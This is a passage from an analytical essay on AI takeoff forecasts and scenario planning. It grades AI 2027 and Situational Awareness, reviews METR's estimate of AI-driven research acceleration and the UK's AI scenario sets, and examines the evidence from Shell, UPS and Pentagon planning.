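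The AI Futures Project responded to the model's problems mainly by building a new one. The *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Lifland also says he never fully trusted the original. It gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030, and in August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. The story's dates mostly didn't come from the original model, so that model's errors don't refute the story.

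Forecasts without a story can fail just as badly. An earlier model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would become transformative from the computing power it would need. According to Alexander's review of the model, quoted in a comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's post, Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, and they improved by about 200 percent, which was enough on its own to throw off the result.

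### The November 2026 update

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead changed their own forecasts a great deal during 2026. In April they brought their dates forward because AI agents had improved at coding faster than they expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), and in August they brought them forward again (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The table gives their median dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire all its software engineers than give it up.

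| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

On November 5, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

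Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. (Taking 80 percent of a doubling as an exponent gives nearly the same figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.) In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't speed up progress that much until about five months later. Less than three months before the update, the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November 2026 at less than 4 percent.

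All the authors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. With AI at roughly this level, a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. The authors also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The summer and November figures measure different things. The summer figure, 75 percent of the story's pace, is an average over revenue, computing power, public attention and other measures. The November figure, five months ahead of the story, covers only how much AI speeds up AI research at one company. In the earlier gradings, a closely related measure had been the furthest behind, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. AI's effect on the speed of AI research matters most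 for a takeoff because the second half of the story depends on it.

The measurement is quite uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main estimate, 1.9, comes from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. It also reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. If the true figure is 1.3, AI's contribution is only about 1.2, and the five-month lead shrinks or disappears. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

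If the estimate is about right, the replacement model did worse than the story. Its dates for coding automation were later in large part because the authors had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, and the size of that speedup was what surprised them in November. The authors accept that their model went wrong, but had not worked out why when they published. One 4 percent event would not prove a model bad by itself, since a forecaster who makes 25 such forecasts should expect one to happen.

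Other observers moved in the same direction without going as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that people are starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Mowshowitz also thinks much of the shift was overdue, because AI companies had been describing this acceleration for months, and considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

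An organization that rewrote its plans after every update would have pushed back its expected takeoff date in December 2025 and brought it forward in April, August and November 2026. These revisions would have taken a lot of effort and left it with roughly the timeline that *AI 2027* started with.

### "Situational Awareness" after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. It argues that AI able to do an AI researcher's job is "strikingly plausible" by 2027 and that superintelligence would follow soon after. The series is an argument rather than a story, but its claims have dates, so people can grade them as they would a scenario's.

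A scorecard that its maker announced under Harris's *How did Leo do* (2026) rated three of eight major predictions as on track after two years: the growth of AI capabilities, the pace of scaling, and investment. It rated as wrong the prediction that freely available models would fade while American companies kept a lasting advantage. Two others were still open: AI that can do an AI researcher's work by 2027 and a formal US government project to build it by 2027 or 2028. It was too early to grade the last two, an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 and a decisive military advantage from superintelligence in the 2030s.

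The prediction about AI researchers is still unresolved in December 2026, but it looks much more likely to come true than it did in June. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the METR report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI has doubled the rate of progress. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That would put the intelligence explosion at the early end of Aschenbrenner's range.

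The conclusion about freely available models hasn't changed. Chinese developers lead in them, and in August their best systems were only about seven months behind the American ones. The very best models are still proprietary, but Aschenbrenner wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets so that rivals would lack the technology, and a seven-month delay falls far short of that. A government that had relied on this part of the essay would have overestimated how long security could hold rivals back.

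Harris called revenue the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner expected $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and in March of that year the highest figure was $60 billion. One reader replied that an error of less than a factor of two, with some months still to go, didn't seem that bad. The forecasts in Epoch AI's survey had been too low by about as much.

### Can anyone score a scenario set?

The British government's AI scenarios can be judged only on coverage, meaning whether any of them resembled what happened. They don't give a sequence of dated events, which a pace score requires, or any probabilities to check.

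The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains the first set, which the Office prepared quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and published in April 2025. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on five factors:

| Factor | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
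| Capability | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Use | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperation between countries | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The scenarios describe 2030, so a comparison with 2026 is only provisional. The closest match is probably Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, in which very capable general systems spread quickly through the economy and nobody can test them for every use. In 2026, a few large companies dominate the most advanced AI, and cooperation between countries is weak, as in most of the scenarios. Unpredictable Advanced AI and the "Wild West" describe the spread of powerful models that anyone can download.

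In 2026, a handful of companies control the best AI systems, hundreds of millions of people use them, and downloadable models are some months behind. None of the five scenarios combines high capability, wide access and heavy use. Every score for access is either 1 or 5, so none describes a world in which the best models are closed and nearly all the less capable ones are open. A department that tested a policy only against the Knife's Edge scenario would have thought it could regulate AI by regulating a few firms.

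The set also lacked a largely favorable scenario, because the Office wanted every future to contain difficult problems for policymakers. None of the five summaries describes AI speeding up its own development, the main subject of *AI 2027*, which was published the same month.

The Government Office for Science warned in the first edition that parts of it might soon become dated, and the June 2026 revision shows some of what did. The Office kept its method and most of its factors but completely rewrote the evidence behind them. The revision cites METR's finding that the length of programming tasks AI could finish about half the time grew from around 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. AI Disappoints, in which systems are only somewhat better than in the early 2020s, no longer made sense even as the slow case. The new set adds Take-Off and a scenario in which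 the economy booms and systems are fairly secure.

The coverage test is easy to pass. The Office expects the real future to include elements of every scenario, so almost any outcome will match some part of the set. A set with all 32 combinations of the original factors would be certain to include the right one but wouldn't help anyone predict which it was. The 19 combinations that the Office's team rejected in 2023 as implausible or incoherent provide a more informative test. If the world in 2030 looks like one of them, the method will have failed in an identifiable way. A list of the 19, with the reasons for rejecting them, would let anyone check whether this had happened.

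A dated story's errors are useful because it is much easier to prove wrong. When events ran at 75 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo could calculate that coding automation would arrive in mid-2027, and that at 60 percent it would arrive in early 2028. A finance ministry could adjust its own deadlines the same way. But this only works while events roughly follow the story. If AI progress stopped, the pace score would drop toward zero, and the ministry would learn that the story was wrong but nothing about its new situation. Slow Burn at least describes a similar situation.

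The British set has the opposite problem. The Office published Take-Off five months before the METR report, so departments that used the new set had already seen a scenario with very rapid progress. But the set gave them no reason to prepare for Take-Off first, ahead of Slow Burn, and it includes no method for using the November evidence to decide which should come first.

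## Did scenario planning prepare companies for sudden change?

Companies have used scenarios since the late 1960s, through several shocks. Most accounts begin with Shell, whose planners described an oil crisis before the one that began in October 1973 and understood much of what was coming. But much less of the company had prepared by that October than the popular story suggests, and studies of other companies don't show that using scenarios made them better prepared.

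### What Shell expected before October 1973

In the late 1960s Shell planned with a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. Its planners also tried using probabilities. In January 1971 they issued a probabilistic forecast which, according to Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, had no room for an oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or $3.50 by 1985. (Michael Jefferson became Shell's chief economist in January 1974 and spent more than five years on its scenario team.)

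Managers could do nothing with the four scenarios of 1971, which ranged from growth as usual to a world that turned to coal and nuclear power. In all four, the producing countries would take more of the oil revenue after 1975, when they were due to renegotiate their agreement with the companies. For the next round, Wack and his colleagues looked at what each producer stood to gain by selling. They expected Iran's reserves to start shrinking after about five years, which would give it a reason to raise prices and perhaps cut production. Saudi Arabia could pump far more, but it would then earn more than it could usefully spend, and oil in the ground might hold its value better than money in a bank. The planners sorted the exporters by their reserves and their ability to spend the income and found none with plenty of both, so no country had both the oil and the motive to keep up with demand.

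A government could examine an AI takeoff in the same way, by listing who could slow it down and who would want to. If the leading company can slow down but has no reason to, and its rivals want a slowdown but can't cause one, a plan that depends on voluntary restraint will probably fail no matter when the takeoff happens.

In September 1972 Shell's top managers saw six scenarios in two families. The A family had an oil supply disruption in 1975, which private companies solved in one version, governments solved in another and nobody solved in the third. In the B family there was enough oil. One B scenario needed about ten years of low growth, and another had everyone muddling through. The planners called the third "three miracles" because it required huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to run down their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no war or accident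 that required spare capacity. Shell's explorers put the chance of the necessary discoveries at about 30 percent in each region. Even with only three regions, the chance of success in all of them would be under 3 percent if the outcomes were independent.

The planners wrote the B scenarios mainly to show managers how many assumptions their optimism depended on. The AI Futures Project's test for policies is similar. Wack thought the B scenarios were the main reason the presentation got top management's attention.

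By 1973 the planners had dropped the B family of scenarios. They treated the disruption as certain and left open only its timing, its size and how everyone would react. A 38-page report in May 1973 presented a single scenario, which it acknowledged was "an extreme assumption". In the months before the crisis, Shell's planners were telling managers one main story, with variations and two "phantom" versions in which the crisis came late, even though Shell is often cited as proof that several contrasting futures work better than one. The planners had examined the alternatives first, and the ones they discarded happened to be wrong.

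Shell's scenarios were right about the direction of events, but the disruption came two years earlier than they expected and was larger. The highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel, in "Energy Crisis". Before joining Shell, Jefferson had given its chairman a guess of $10 to $12 for the years after 1976, and he wrote half a century later that the actual rise was in line with it. The scenarios did better than the probabilistic forecast of 1971 but, by Jefferson's account, worse than his guess.

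### What the managers did about it

After the September 1972 presentation, Shell's top managers extended scenario planning to the central offices and the larger operating companies, and they agreed to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. Neither decision canceled any refineries or tankers. The planners then asked the big refining and marketing companies to test their strategies against two of the A scenarios, but only a minority of Shell's decision centers acted on the scenarios.

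The 1973 scenarios were blunter. The planners told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told refiners and marketers that their industry was about to become low-growth. Wack believed that these warnings worked because they addressed the managers' deepest concerns. But he also writes that the events of October convinced any managers who still had doubts, and that the planners only appreciated the power of scenarios once the embargo had begun.

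Part of the benefit was that Shell's managers understood the shock faster once it came. Managers from Finland to New Zealand already knew what the planners meant by "the rapids", so they could treat the embargo as the start of a different oil market while other companies perhaps waited for the old one to return. This would help much less in an AI takeoff lasting a few months. Shell was also already more decentralized than the other large oil companies. Its national companies could adapt to local conditions without waiting for London, and they might have coped fairly well without scenarios.

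The best-documented investment that followed from Shell's early scenarios was a bad one. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power took a much larger share of the energy market, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which was developing a gas-cooled reactor. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought out Shell's share in 1981. Jimmy Davidson, Shell's head of planning at the time, recalled that the scenario work had "resulted directly" in the company's coal and nuclear investments. Anyone who credits the scenarios with Shell's successes should probably also blame them for this purchase.

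Jefferson's own examples are less dramatic and more convincing. In the mid-1970s Shell's chemicals business saw sales recovering and considered a major expansion. Jefferson persuaded its planners that customers were only refilling their stocks. In 1981 senior managers wanted reasons to expand oil refining in Europe, and he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk the planners out of it. In his experience the scenarios influenced investment mainly by reducing "ill-founded optimism". These examples involve specific decisions with a clear alternative, which most accounts of scenario planning lack, though Jefferson is describing his own successes.

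### Did Shell do better than its rivals?

Shell (2013) credits the 1973 scenarios with gains "running into the billions of dollars" from refineries and other installations that the company sold or chose not to replace. It does not list the sales, give their dates or compare Shell with other oil companies. Some of those decisions may well have followed from the scenarios. But once demand had stopped growing, a company could see without a scenario that it had too many refineries, so judging the scenarios' effect requires knowing how much earlier Shell acted than the others.

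In the popular version of the story, told by the management training site Mind Tools, Shell rose from seventh to second among oil companies by profit in a single year. Even if the ranking is correct, it is weak evidence that scenario planning helped. If some event shuffled the profits of seven companies at random, the last-place company would have a two-in-seven chance, or about 29 percent, of landing in the top two. The oil crisis could have reordered the industry for reasons unrelated to planning, such as the location of each company's oil fields.

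In *Living in the Futures*, Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) report "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than other companies, even in the case of the 1970s oil crisis. One had worked on Shell's scenario team for nearly a decade, the other had been a senior Shell executive, and they interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario operation. They do think that narrower scenarios, written for a particular project or country, led to better decisions. They say the better-known global scenarios had only indirect business value.

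Turnbull (2022) notes in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, a history based partly on Wack's papers, that other oil companies were also warning governments about shortages. If they reached a similar conclusion without Shell's method, the method can't fully explain why Shell reached it.

### How the legend grew

The first two articles by Shell staff about the scenarios, published in 1979 and 1980, described a practical way to cope with an uncertain oil supply and did not mention Wack. In the more colorful story, Wack was a mystically trained Frenchman who taught oil executives to see the future. Fosbrook traces that story largely to one journalist, Art Kleiner. In 1989 a publisher starting a line of business books commissioned Kleiner to write about unconventional thinkers. Napier Collyns, a member of the original scenario team, suggested Wack as a subject.

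Kleiner then ghostwrote books for two other Shell planners, Peter Schwartz and Arie de Geus, and helped shape Peter Senge's bestseller *The Fifth Discipline*, which also praised Shell's scenarios. In a later profile in strategy+business, Kleiner called Wack "the father of scenario planning", though Herman Kahn also had a reasonable claim to that title. A manager who read the story in all these places might have thought that several independent writers had confirmed it. Schwartz and Collyns also had a commercial interest in the story, because they had helped found Global Business Network.

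Turnbull accepts much of this but thinks Fosbrook underrates the scenarios. Turnbull argues that Wack's papers show his work did influence the company, and that British archives suggest the method also affected the government's response to the crisis. The two historians disagree less than they seem to, because Turnbull's evidence is mostly about influence, while Fosbrook's doubts are mostly about strategy and money. Scenarios can change what executives talk about, whom they warn and how they interpret the news without making the company more profitable. Wilkinson and Kupers take a view close to Fosbrook's on strategy. Their book on Shell's scenarios, which Fosbrook quotes, calls the evidence of a direct connection to strategy "circumstantial, at best".

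Fosbrook cites harsher critics at Shell, who called the scenarios an enormous distraction that had wasted very large sums by sending the company down blind alleys. Managers nearly shut down the scenario operation at least three times.

### The shocks after 1973

One success could be luck, so it helps to see how the company handled later surprises with the same method. In March 1976, on a transatlantic flight, Jefferson had a sudden hunch that opponents of the Shah of Iran would eventually overthrow him. Only one other member of the scenario team took it seriously. By June 1978 the scenarios mentioned a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia, where a careful reader might notice it. The Shah fell early the next year, and oil prices jumped again.

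Jefferson blames the two most senior planners, Wack and Ted Newland, whom he calls "incorrigible optimists". He says they neglected the danger in the Middle East and then prepared too late for the fall in prices that followed. They had also taken seriously "New Belle Epoque", a 1974 scenario of peace and prosperity, while most of their colleagues found the gloomier scenario paired with it more realistic. Jefferson had moved to Shell's European organization by the time it issued "Hard Times" in November 1979. In that scenario, oil prices rose sharply, fell, and then partly recovered, roughly as they did over the next seven years.

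According to the introduction to Wack's article, Shell sold its surplus oil in 1981 before prices collapsed, while other companies were stockpiling after the outbreak of the Iran-Iraq war. This is better evidence than the 1973 story because it compares Shell's decision with those its rivals made at the time. It doesn't show which scenario, if any, persuaded Shell to sell. If Jefferson is right about the senior planners, the regional office may deserve more of the credit than the famous team in London. Two groups trained in the same method saw quite different futures, which suggests that the choice of people mattered at least as much as the method.

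Through much of the 1980s, Shell's top managers largely ignored the global scenarios. Later planners responded by interviewing executives about their concerns. One new head of the team spent six months on more than 100 interviews of three or four hours each. The interviews made the scenarios more relevant, but an organization preparing for AI should be careful with this method, because executives who have never worried about a takeoff are unlikely to bring it up.

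Shell's scenario team did better in one respect during the financial crisis of 2008, giving the executive committee scenarios of recession and recovery within days of the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers. It could work so fast because it had already used a large model of the energy market to trace the effects of a deep recession. But the model, built for the 2007 scenarios, did not include the crisis itself, the American shale-gas boom or Germany's decision to speed up its move to renewable energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. The ability to write a new scenario in days would be useful in an AI takeoff, perhaps more useful than a collection of old scenarios.

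Hiar (2020) reports in *An oil giant predicted future warming — but missed the virus* that Shell's scenario team seems to have missed the coronavirus entirely, although its chief executive said that the company had foreseen a global pandemic and misjudged the danger to the economy. Both can be true, because a company can list "pandemic" as a risk without working out what happens to oil demand when people stop traveling. Similarly, a bank could list "AI automates AI research" as a risk without asking what would happen to its loans to software companies.

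### One scenario, one purchase at UPS

The delivery company UPS is the other case people often cite. In the late 1990s it considered four futures for its business. In one, consumers had more power and UPS needed to be closer to them. According to accounts of its planning, this scenario led UPS to buy Mail Boxes Etc., a chain of shops that pack and send parcels, in 2001.

This is a clearer link between a scenario and a decision than anything Shell did before October 1973. But it is weak evidence for using four scenarios, because UPS seems to have found one future persuasive and acted on it rather than looking for a strategy that suited all four. A single well-chosen story about demanding consumers might have led to the same purchase, although UPS might never have written that story without the other three. UPS's rival FedEx bought Kinko's, a chain of copy shops, about three years later, so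 companies could reach a similar decision in other ways.

### Studies of more than one company

*Does Scenario Planning Affect Performance?* (Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis, 2001) looked beyond the famous cases, comparing scenario use with company performance in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting. It found some association with better financial results but no consistent benefit across its measures, and it described both industry studies as exploratory. The water companies and consultancies also had little in common with a firm whose whole market changes in a month.

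Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) followed large companies over a longer period in *Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance*. They judged how much foresight each company needed in 2008, compared that with how developed its foresight practices were, and looked at its results in 2015. Companies whose practices matched their needs were 33 percent more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown 200 percent more. The time gap is a strength of the study because profits in 2015 can't have paid for planning in 2008. But the study's measure of foresight covers much more than scenarios, including how a company scans for new trends and whether anyone listens to the people who spot them, so a company could score well without ever writing a scenario.

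The most direct test of scenario workshops found no effect. Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, ran scenario projects in four organizations. They interviewed about six people in each, held workshops to choose the axes of a 2x2 matrix, wrote the scenarios and had participants rate their current strategies against them. Forty-two participants filled in a survey on how well their organization noticed changes, set strategy, tested ideas and carried them out, once before the first workshop and again after the last, about four months later.

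The average scores moved by 0.06 to 0.11 points on a scale from 0 to 6, which chance could easily explain. The sample was slightly smaller than the 45 people the researchers calculated they needed, so they could have missed a small effect. A large effect is unlikely because the margins of error extended to only about a third of a point.

This study supports only limited conclusions because it had no comparison group, and participants answered the second survey as the last workshop ended, before they could have used the scenarios in any real decision. It also measured how agile people thought their organization was. Someone who learns in a workshop that the company would take a year to respond to a crisis might give it a lower score afterwards and still be better prepared. Even so, Chermack and colleagues wrote that there had been no research to support or refute the claim, which consultants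 had been making for decades, that scenarios make decision makers more agile.

### Would the successful companies have succeeded anyway?

Well-run companies are more likely to have time and money for scenarios and more likely to survive a shock, which alone can make scenarios look effective. Suppose that 100 well-run companies and 100 badly run ones face a shock, and that scenarios make no difference to survival. Seventy percent of the well-run companies survive, as do 40 percent of the badly run ones. If 60 of the well-run companies and 20 of the badly run ones use scenarios, 50 of the 80 users survive (62.5 percent), compared with 60 of the 120 non-users (50 percent). A survey would find a 12.5-point gap, which researchers might wrongly attribute to scenarios.

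Rohrbeck and Kum measured planning first and profits later, but that doesn't remove this problem if most companies that were well run in 2008 were still well run in 2015. A better study would match companies on profits and management beforehand, then check what each one had canceled, bought or rehearsed before the shock.

Failures also get less attention. General Electric was using scenarios by 1967, before Shell's became famous, and Fosbrook notes that it still suffered a steep drop in market share in the 1980s. Hardly anyone cites GE as a lesson in scenario planning. Global Business Network failed to foresee the collapse of the technology bubble in 2000, although it had profited heavily from the boom, and Monitor Group, the consulting company that bought it, later went bankrupt. These cases don't prove that scenarios are useless, since companies succeed or fail for many reasons, but writers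 about Shell have seldom applied the same caution to its success.

Some of the evidence comes from people who were involved in the work they describe. Wack, Jefferson, Wilkinson and Kupers all worked for Shell, and *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005), which presents scenarios as Shell's answer to the failure of forecasts, had a co-author at the company. Chermack and colleagues ran the workshops they evaluated. Their paper also repeats, as background, the claim that scenarios let Shell react quickly and successfully to the 1973 price rise. It cites books by Schwartz and Kees van der Heijden, who both led Shell's scenario team, so the paper may be repeating the company's own account.

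But insiders have not always favored the method. Jefferson criticizes the most celebrated planners by name, Wilkinson and Kupers abandoned the best story about their former employer, and Chermack and colleagues published a result unfavorable to their own specialty. Insiders' praise deserves less weight than an outsider's would, and their criticism probably deserves more.

Reviews of the research are lukewarm. *Scenario Planning Effectiveness, Creativity and the Shipping Industry* (Gökmen, 2022) found evidence for several of the benefits planners hope for, but also some undesirable effects on the people who use scenarios. It concluded that the method may not suit everyone or every situation. Gökmen also found no documented theory of why scenario planning works when it does. Without one, it's hard to say whether a result from an oil company in the 1970s should hold for an AI company today.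 Balarezo and Nielsen's earlier review was more negative.

### What companies' experience says about format

None of these company studies compares a single detailed story with a set of contrasting ones. Chermack and colleagues tested only the matrix, and Rohrbeck and Kum measured many practices together. Shell's reputation doesn't settle the matter either. Wilkinson and Kupers say that the 2x2 matrix was never central to Shell's practice, so the company's experience in the 1973 oil crisis is weak evidence for matrix workshops.

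Shell learned by trial and error how many scenarios to write. Its early sets had six or seven, which Wack later considered far too many. By the mid-1970s three was common, but managers tended to pick the middle one as a best guess and ignore the others. From 1989 the team usually wrote two, which people could remember and which left no middle one to pick. These lessons come from people who watched managers use scenarios for years, not from experiments.

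The warning against defaulting to the middle scenario is still useful for AI, because it's natural to sort AI scenarios by speed. A busy official who wants a best guess from the British government's 2026 set will probably choose the continued-progress scenario because it is in the middle, and would then be planning with a single forecast.

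## Did multiple scenarios prepare armed forces and governments?

Many of Shell's managers ignored the company's scenarios, but the American armed services have less choice, because the Pentagon tells them in its guidance to start from its scenarios when they work out what forces they need. Planners pick a possible war, specify the enemy, the warning time and the plan of attack, and calculate how many troops, ships and aircraft it would take to win. If the country wants to be able to fight two wars at once, they calculate the forces needed for both together. The results affect military budgets for years and the equipment the services have for decades.

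Defense planners long relied on one or two fixed scenarios. They later built a larger set, which turned out to be nearly as rigid.

### Forces built for one or two wars

From the 1960s, American planners sized their forces against a "bounding threat", a case so demanding that forces able to handle it should also cope with other wars. The RAND analyst Paul Davis argued for years against this method. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), he calls it a trick that had worked reasonably well during the Cold War. The Soviet Union threatened the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so preparing for it produced some forces of each kind.

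After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Pentagon planned instead for two regional wars, one with Iraq and one with North Korea. The scenarios fixed the enemies, the warning times, the troop deployment dates and the units on each side. Officials planned for larger Iraqi and North Korean threats than seemed likely. Davis complains that the system behaved "as though the illustrative scenarios were 'the' scenarios."

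Both scenarios began with a regional power's army invading its neighbor, and both required the United States to rush troops across an ocean, so a force designed for them could be short of people who can keep order in a foreign city. For this reason, a government commission led by Gary Hart and Warren Rudman criticized the two-war standard around the end of the 1990s and wanted separate forces for stability operations and homeland security. Another commission of the period defended the standard as a useful way to decide which forces to keep after the Cold War. An AI ministry could also prepare too narrowly if it used two takeoff scenarios that both start inside an American company.

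Davis objects to treating one version of a war as if it covered everything the forces must be able to do, but still wants planners to use specific scenarios. People worry more creatively about a real enemy than an abstract one, and the same is probably true of a named AI company.

### Testing a force across many cases

Davis's alternative, capabilities-based planning, starts with a long list of possible wars but doesn't develop each into a full story. Planners use the list to find tasks that matter in many of the wars, such as stopping an invasion quickly, and then test each task under widely varying conditions. Davis compares this to designing a helicopter without knowing where it will fly. A designer who has thought about mountains and deserts will probably make sure it can cope with thin air and dust.

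Davis (2012) describes the aim as a strategy that can take on new missions, adapt to unforeseen circumstances and survive shocks. A strategy that does well in the standard case may fail in most others.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can change a decision. An attacker has six brigades on a border and adds two each week it prepares. The defender needs half as many brigades as the attacker to hold the line. It has one brigade there now, and its ships can bring two more each week, or one if the ports are damaged. It can afford either to buy faster ships, which would bring three a week (one and a half through damaged ports), or to station two more brigades permanently near the border.

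| Case | Brigades needed | Faster ships | Two more brigades in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks' warning, ports intact | 7 | 13 | 11 |
| Four weeks' warning, ports damaged | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Two weeks' warning, ports damaged | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| No warning | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The stationed brigades are sufficient in all four cases. The ships look better if the official scenario is the first row, but they fail in two of the other three. The planners didn't need to know which case was most likely, or to write a story about any of them.

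The example also shows why planners can't just prepare for the worst case. With no warning, the defender has the least time, but the attacker is also at its weakest. *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense* (Davis, 2016) makes this point and recommends a "spanning set" of test cases that each strain the forces in a different way. To find these cases, analysts would run simple models over many combinations of conditions and color the results green for likely success, yellow for uncertainty and red for likely failure. They would then study only the most revealing cases in detail.

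AI takeoff probably has no single worst case either. A takeoff next year would leave very little time to prepare. One in 2035 would leave more time, but could go much faster once it began because far more computing power would be available. A ministry that prepared only for an early takeoff might respond too slowly to a later one.

Planners still have to choose which tasks and conditions to test, and they can choose badly. Davis's illustrative list from 2002 has 15 possible conflicts, including an American invasion to change a hostile government, as happened in Iraq the next year. But neither that list nor the seven priority tasks Davis drew from it includes a long occupation. The list was only meant to cover forces sent abroad, and Davis didn't claim it was complete. Several of the tasks stress speed, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan lasted for years. The Pentagon had adopted capabilities-based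 planning under Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld in 2001, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that advocates of ground forces later criticized Rumsfeld's approach for shortchanging soldiers. The magazine's editorial *Threats or Capabilities?* concluded that planners need to base their plans on a mixture of specific threats and general capabilities.

### Assumption-based planning

RAND also developed a method that starts from an existing plan instead of a list of futures. It did so mainly for the US Army, according to RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, sets out five steps:

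1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Find those that are both "load-bearing", so that the plan would need major changes if they failed, and vulnerable to some plausible event.
3. Choose signposts, which are observable signs that an assumption is getting weaker or stronger.
4. Take shaping actions to keep the assumption from failing.
5. Take hedging actions to prepare in case it fails anyway.

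For example, a financial regulator might plan to test every new AI model for four months before banks may use it. The plan assumes that a model will still be worth using after four months, testers can recognize dangerous behavior, and banks will obey. Faster AI progress could make the first assumption false, and a good signpost of this would be a developer releasing two major models within six months. As a shaping action, the regulator could persuade developers to hand over models before release so that testing starts earlier. As a hedge, it could write a rule now that lets banks use untested models for a few low-risk jobs.

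This takes much less work than writing a set of scenarios, and officials who disagree about the future can do it together. It also gives them practical steps they can take right away, which many scenario reports don't. Its main weakness is that people have to notice an assumption before they can examine it. A detailed story may reveal an assumption nobody had listed when the plot stops making sense, so the two methods probably work well together.

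A signpost also has to appear early enough to act on. If the regulator needs five months to change its rules and the whole takeoff lasts three, the signpost will come too late, so the regulator has to put the hedge in place before any signpost appears.

### How the Pentagon's scenarios became too slow

In 2002 the Pentagon created a system, later called Support for Strategic Analysis, for producing shared scenarios. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had been frustrated that each service used its own assumptions, which tended to favor the forces it already wanted. If the Navy asked for ships and the Air Force for fighters, he had no common basis for comparing the requests.

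The system was meant to produce three documents for each threat. The first described the threat and the general strategy for meeting it. The second explained how American forces would fight and which major units they would use. The third, the Detailed View, estimated the number and type of all the units needed, so that the services could use the figures in their computer models of a war.

The fullest public account of what went wrong is *Defense Strategy* (2019) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Over about a year and a half, GAO read Pentagon guidance, checked the state of the documents produced since 2012, and interviewed officials from the four services and the three offices in charge.

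They found that a single Detailed View had taken one to two years to build and approve, because the services wanted extensive detail for their models and officials wanted everybody to agree on it. The result was so intricate that it was hard to vary. The office responsible stopped making Detailed Views in 2011 or 2012 (Davis and GAO give different years), and some of the detail moved into the second document, which also became slow to produce. The Joint Staff stopped writing that document in 2015. In March 2018 it retired all the versions because they were out of date or didn't fit the new defense strategy.

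All four services told GAO that they needed the scenarios to prepare their budgets, and they updated old ones themselves when the intelligence changed. But once each service had made its own changes, nobody could compare the results, which was the problem Rumsfeld had wanted to solve. Senior leaders found the analysis unconvincing. A 2016 Pentagon memo conceded that wars and budget cuts, not the scenario system, had caused the large shifts in spending since the Cold War.

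The planners meant each scenario to be a starting point for many variations. Davis found that variations were rare because each one needed a new plan of operations and new data, which took a lot of work to coordinate. The first document described a war full of dilemmas and uncertainties, but the second covered only one narrow path through it. The Pentagon therefore had a scenario for each type of war, but its analysts mostly studied a single detailed story about each.

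This suggests that a government would not overcome the limits of *AI 2027* by commissioning five stories of the same length. If each took a year to agree on, the first would be out of date before the last was finished.

### Why the services avoided awkward questions

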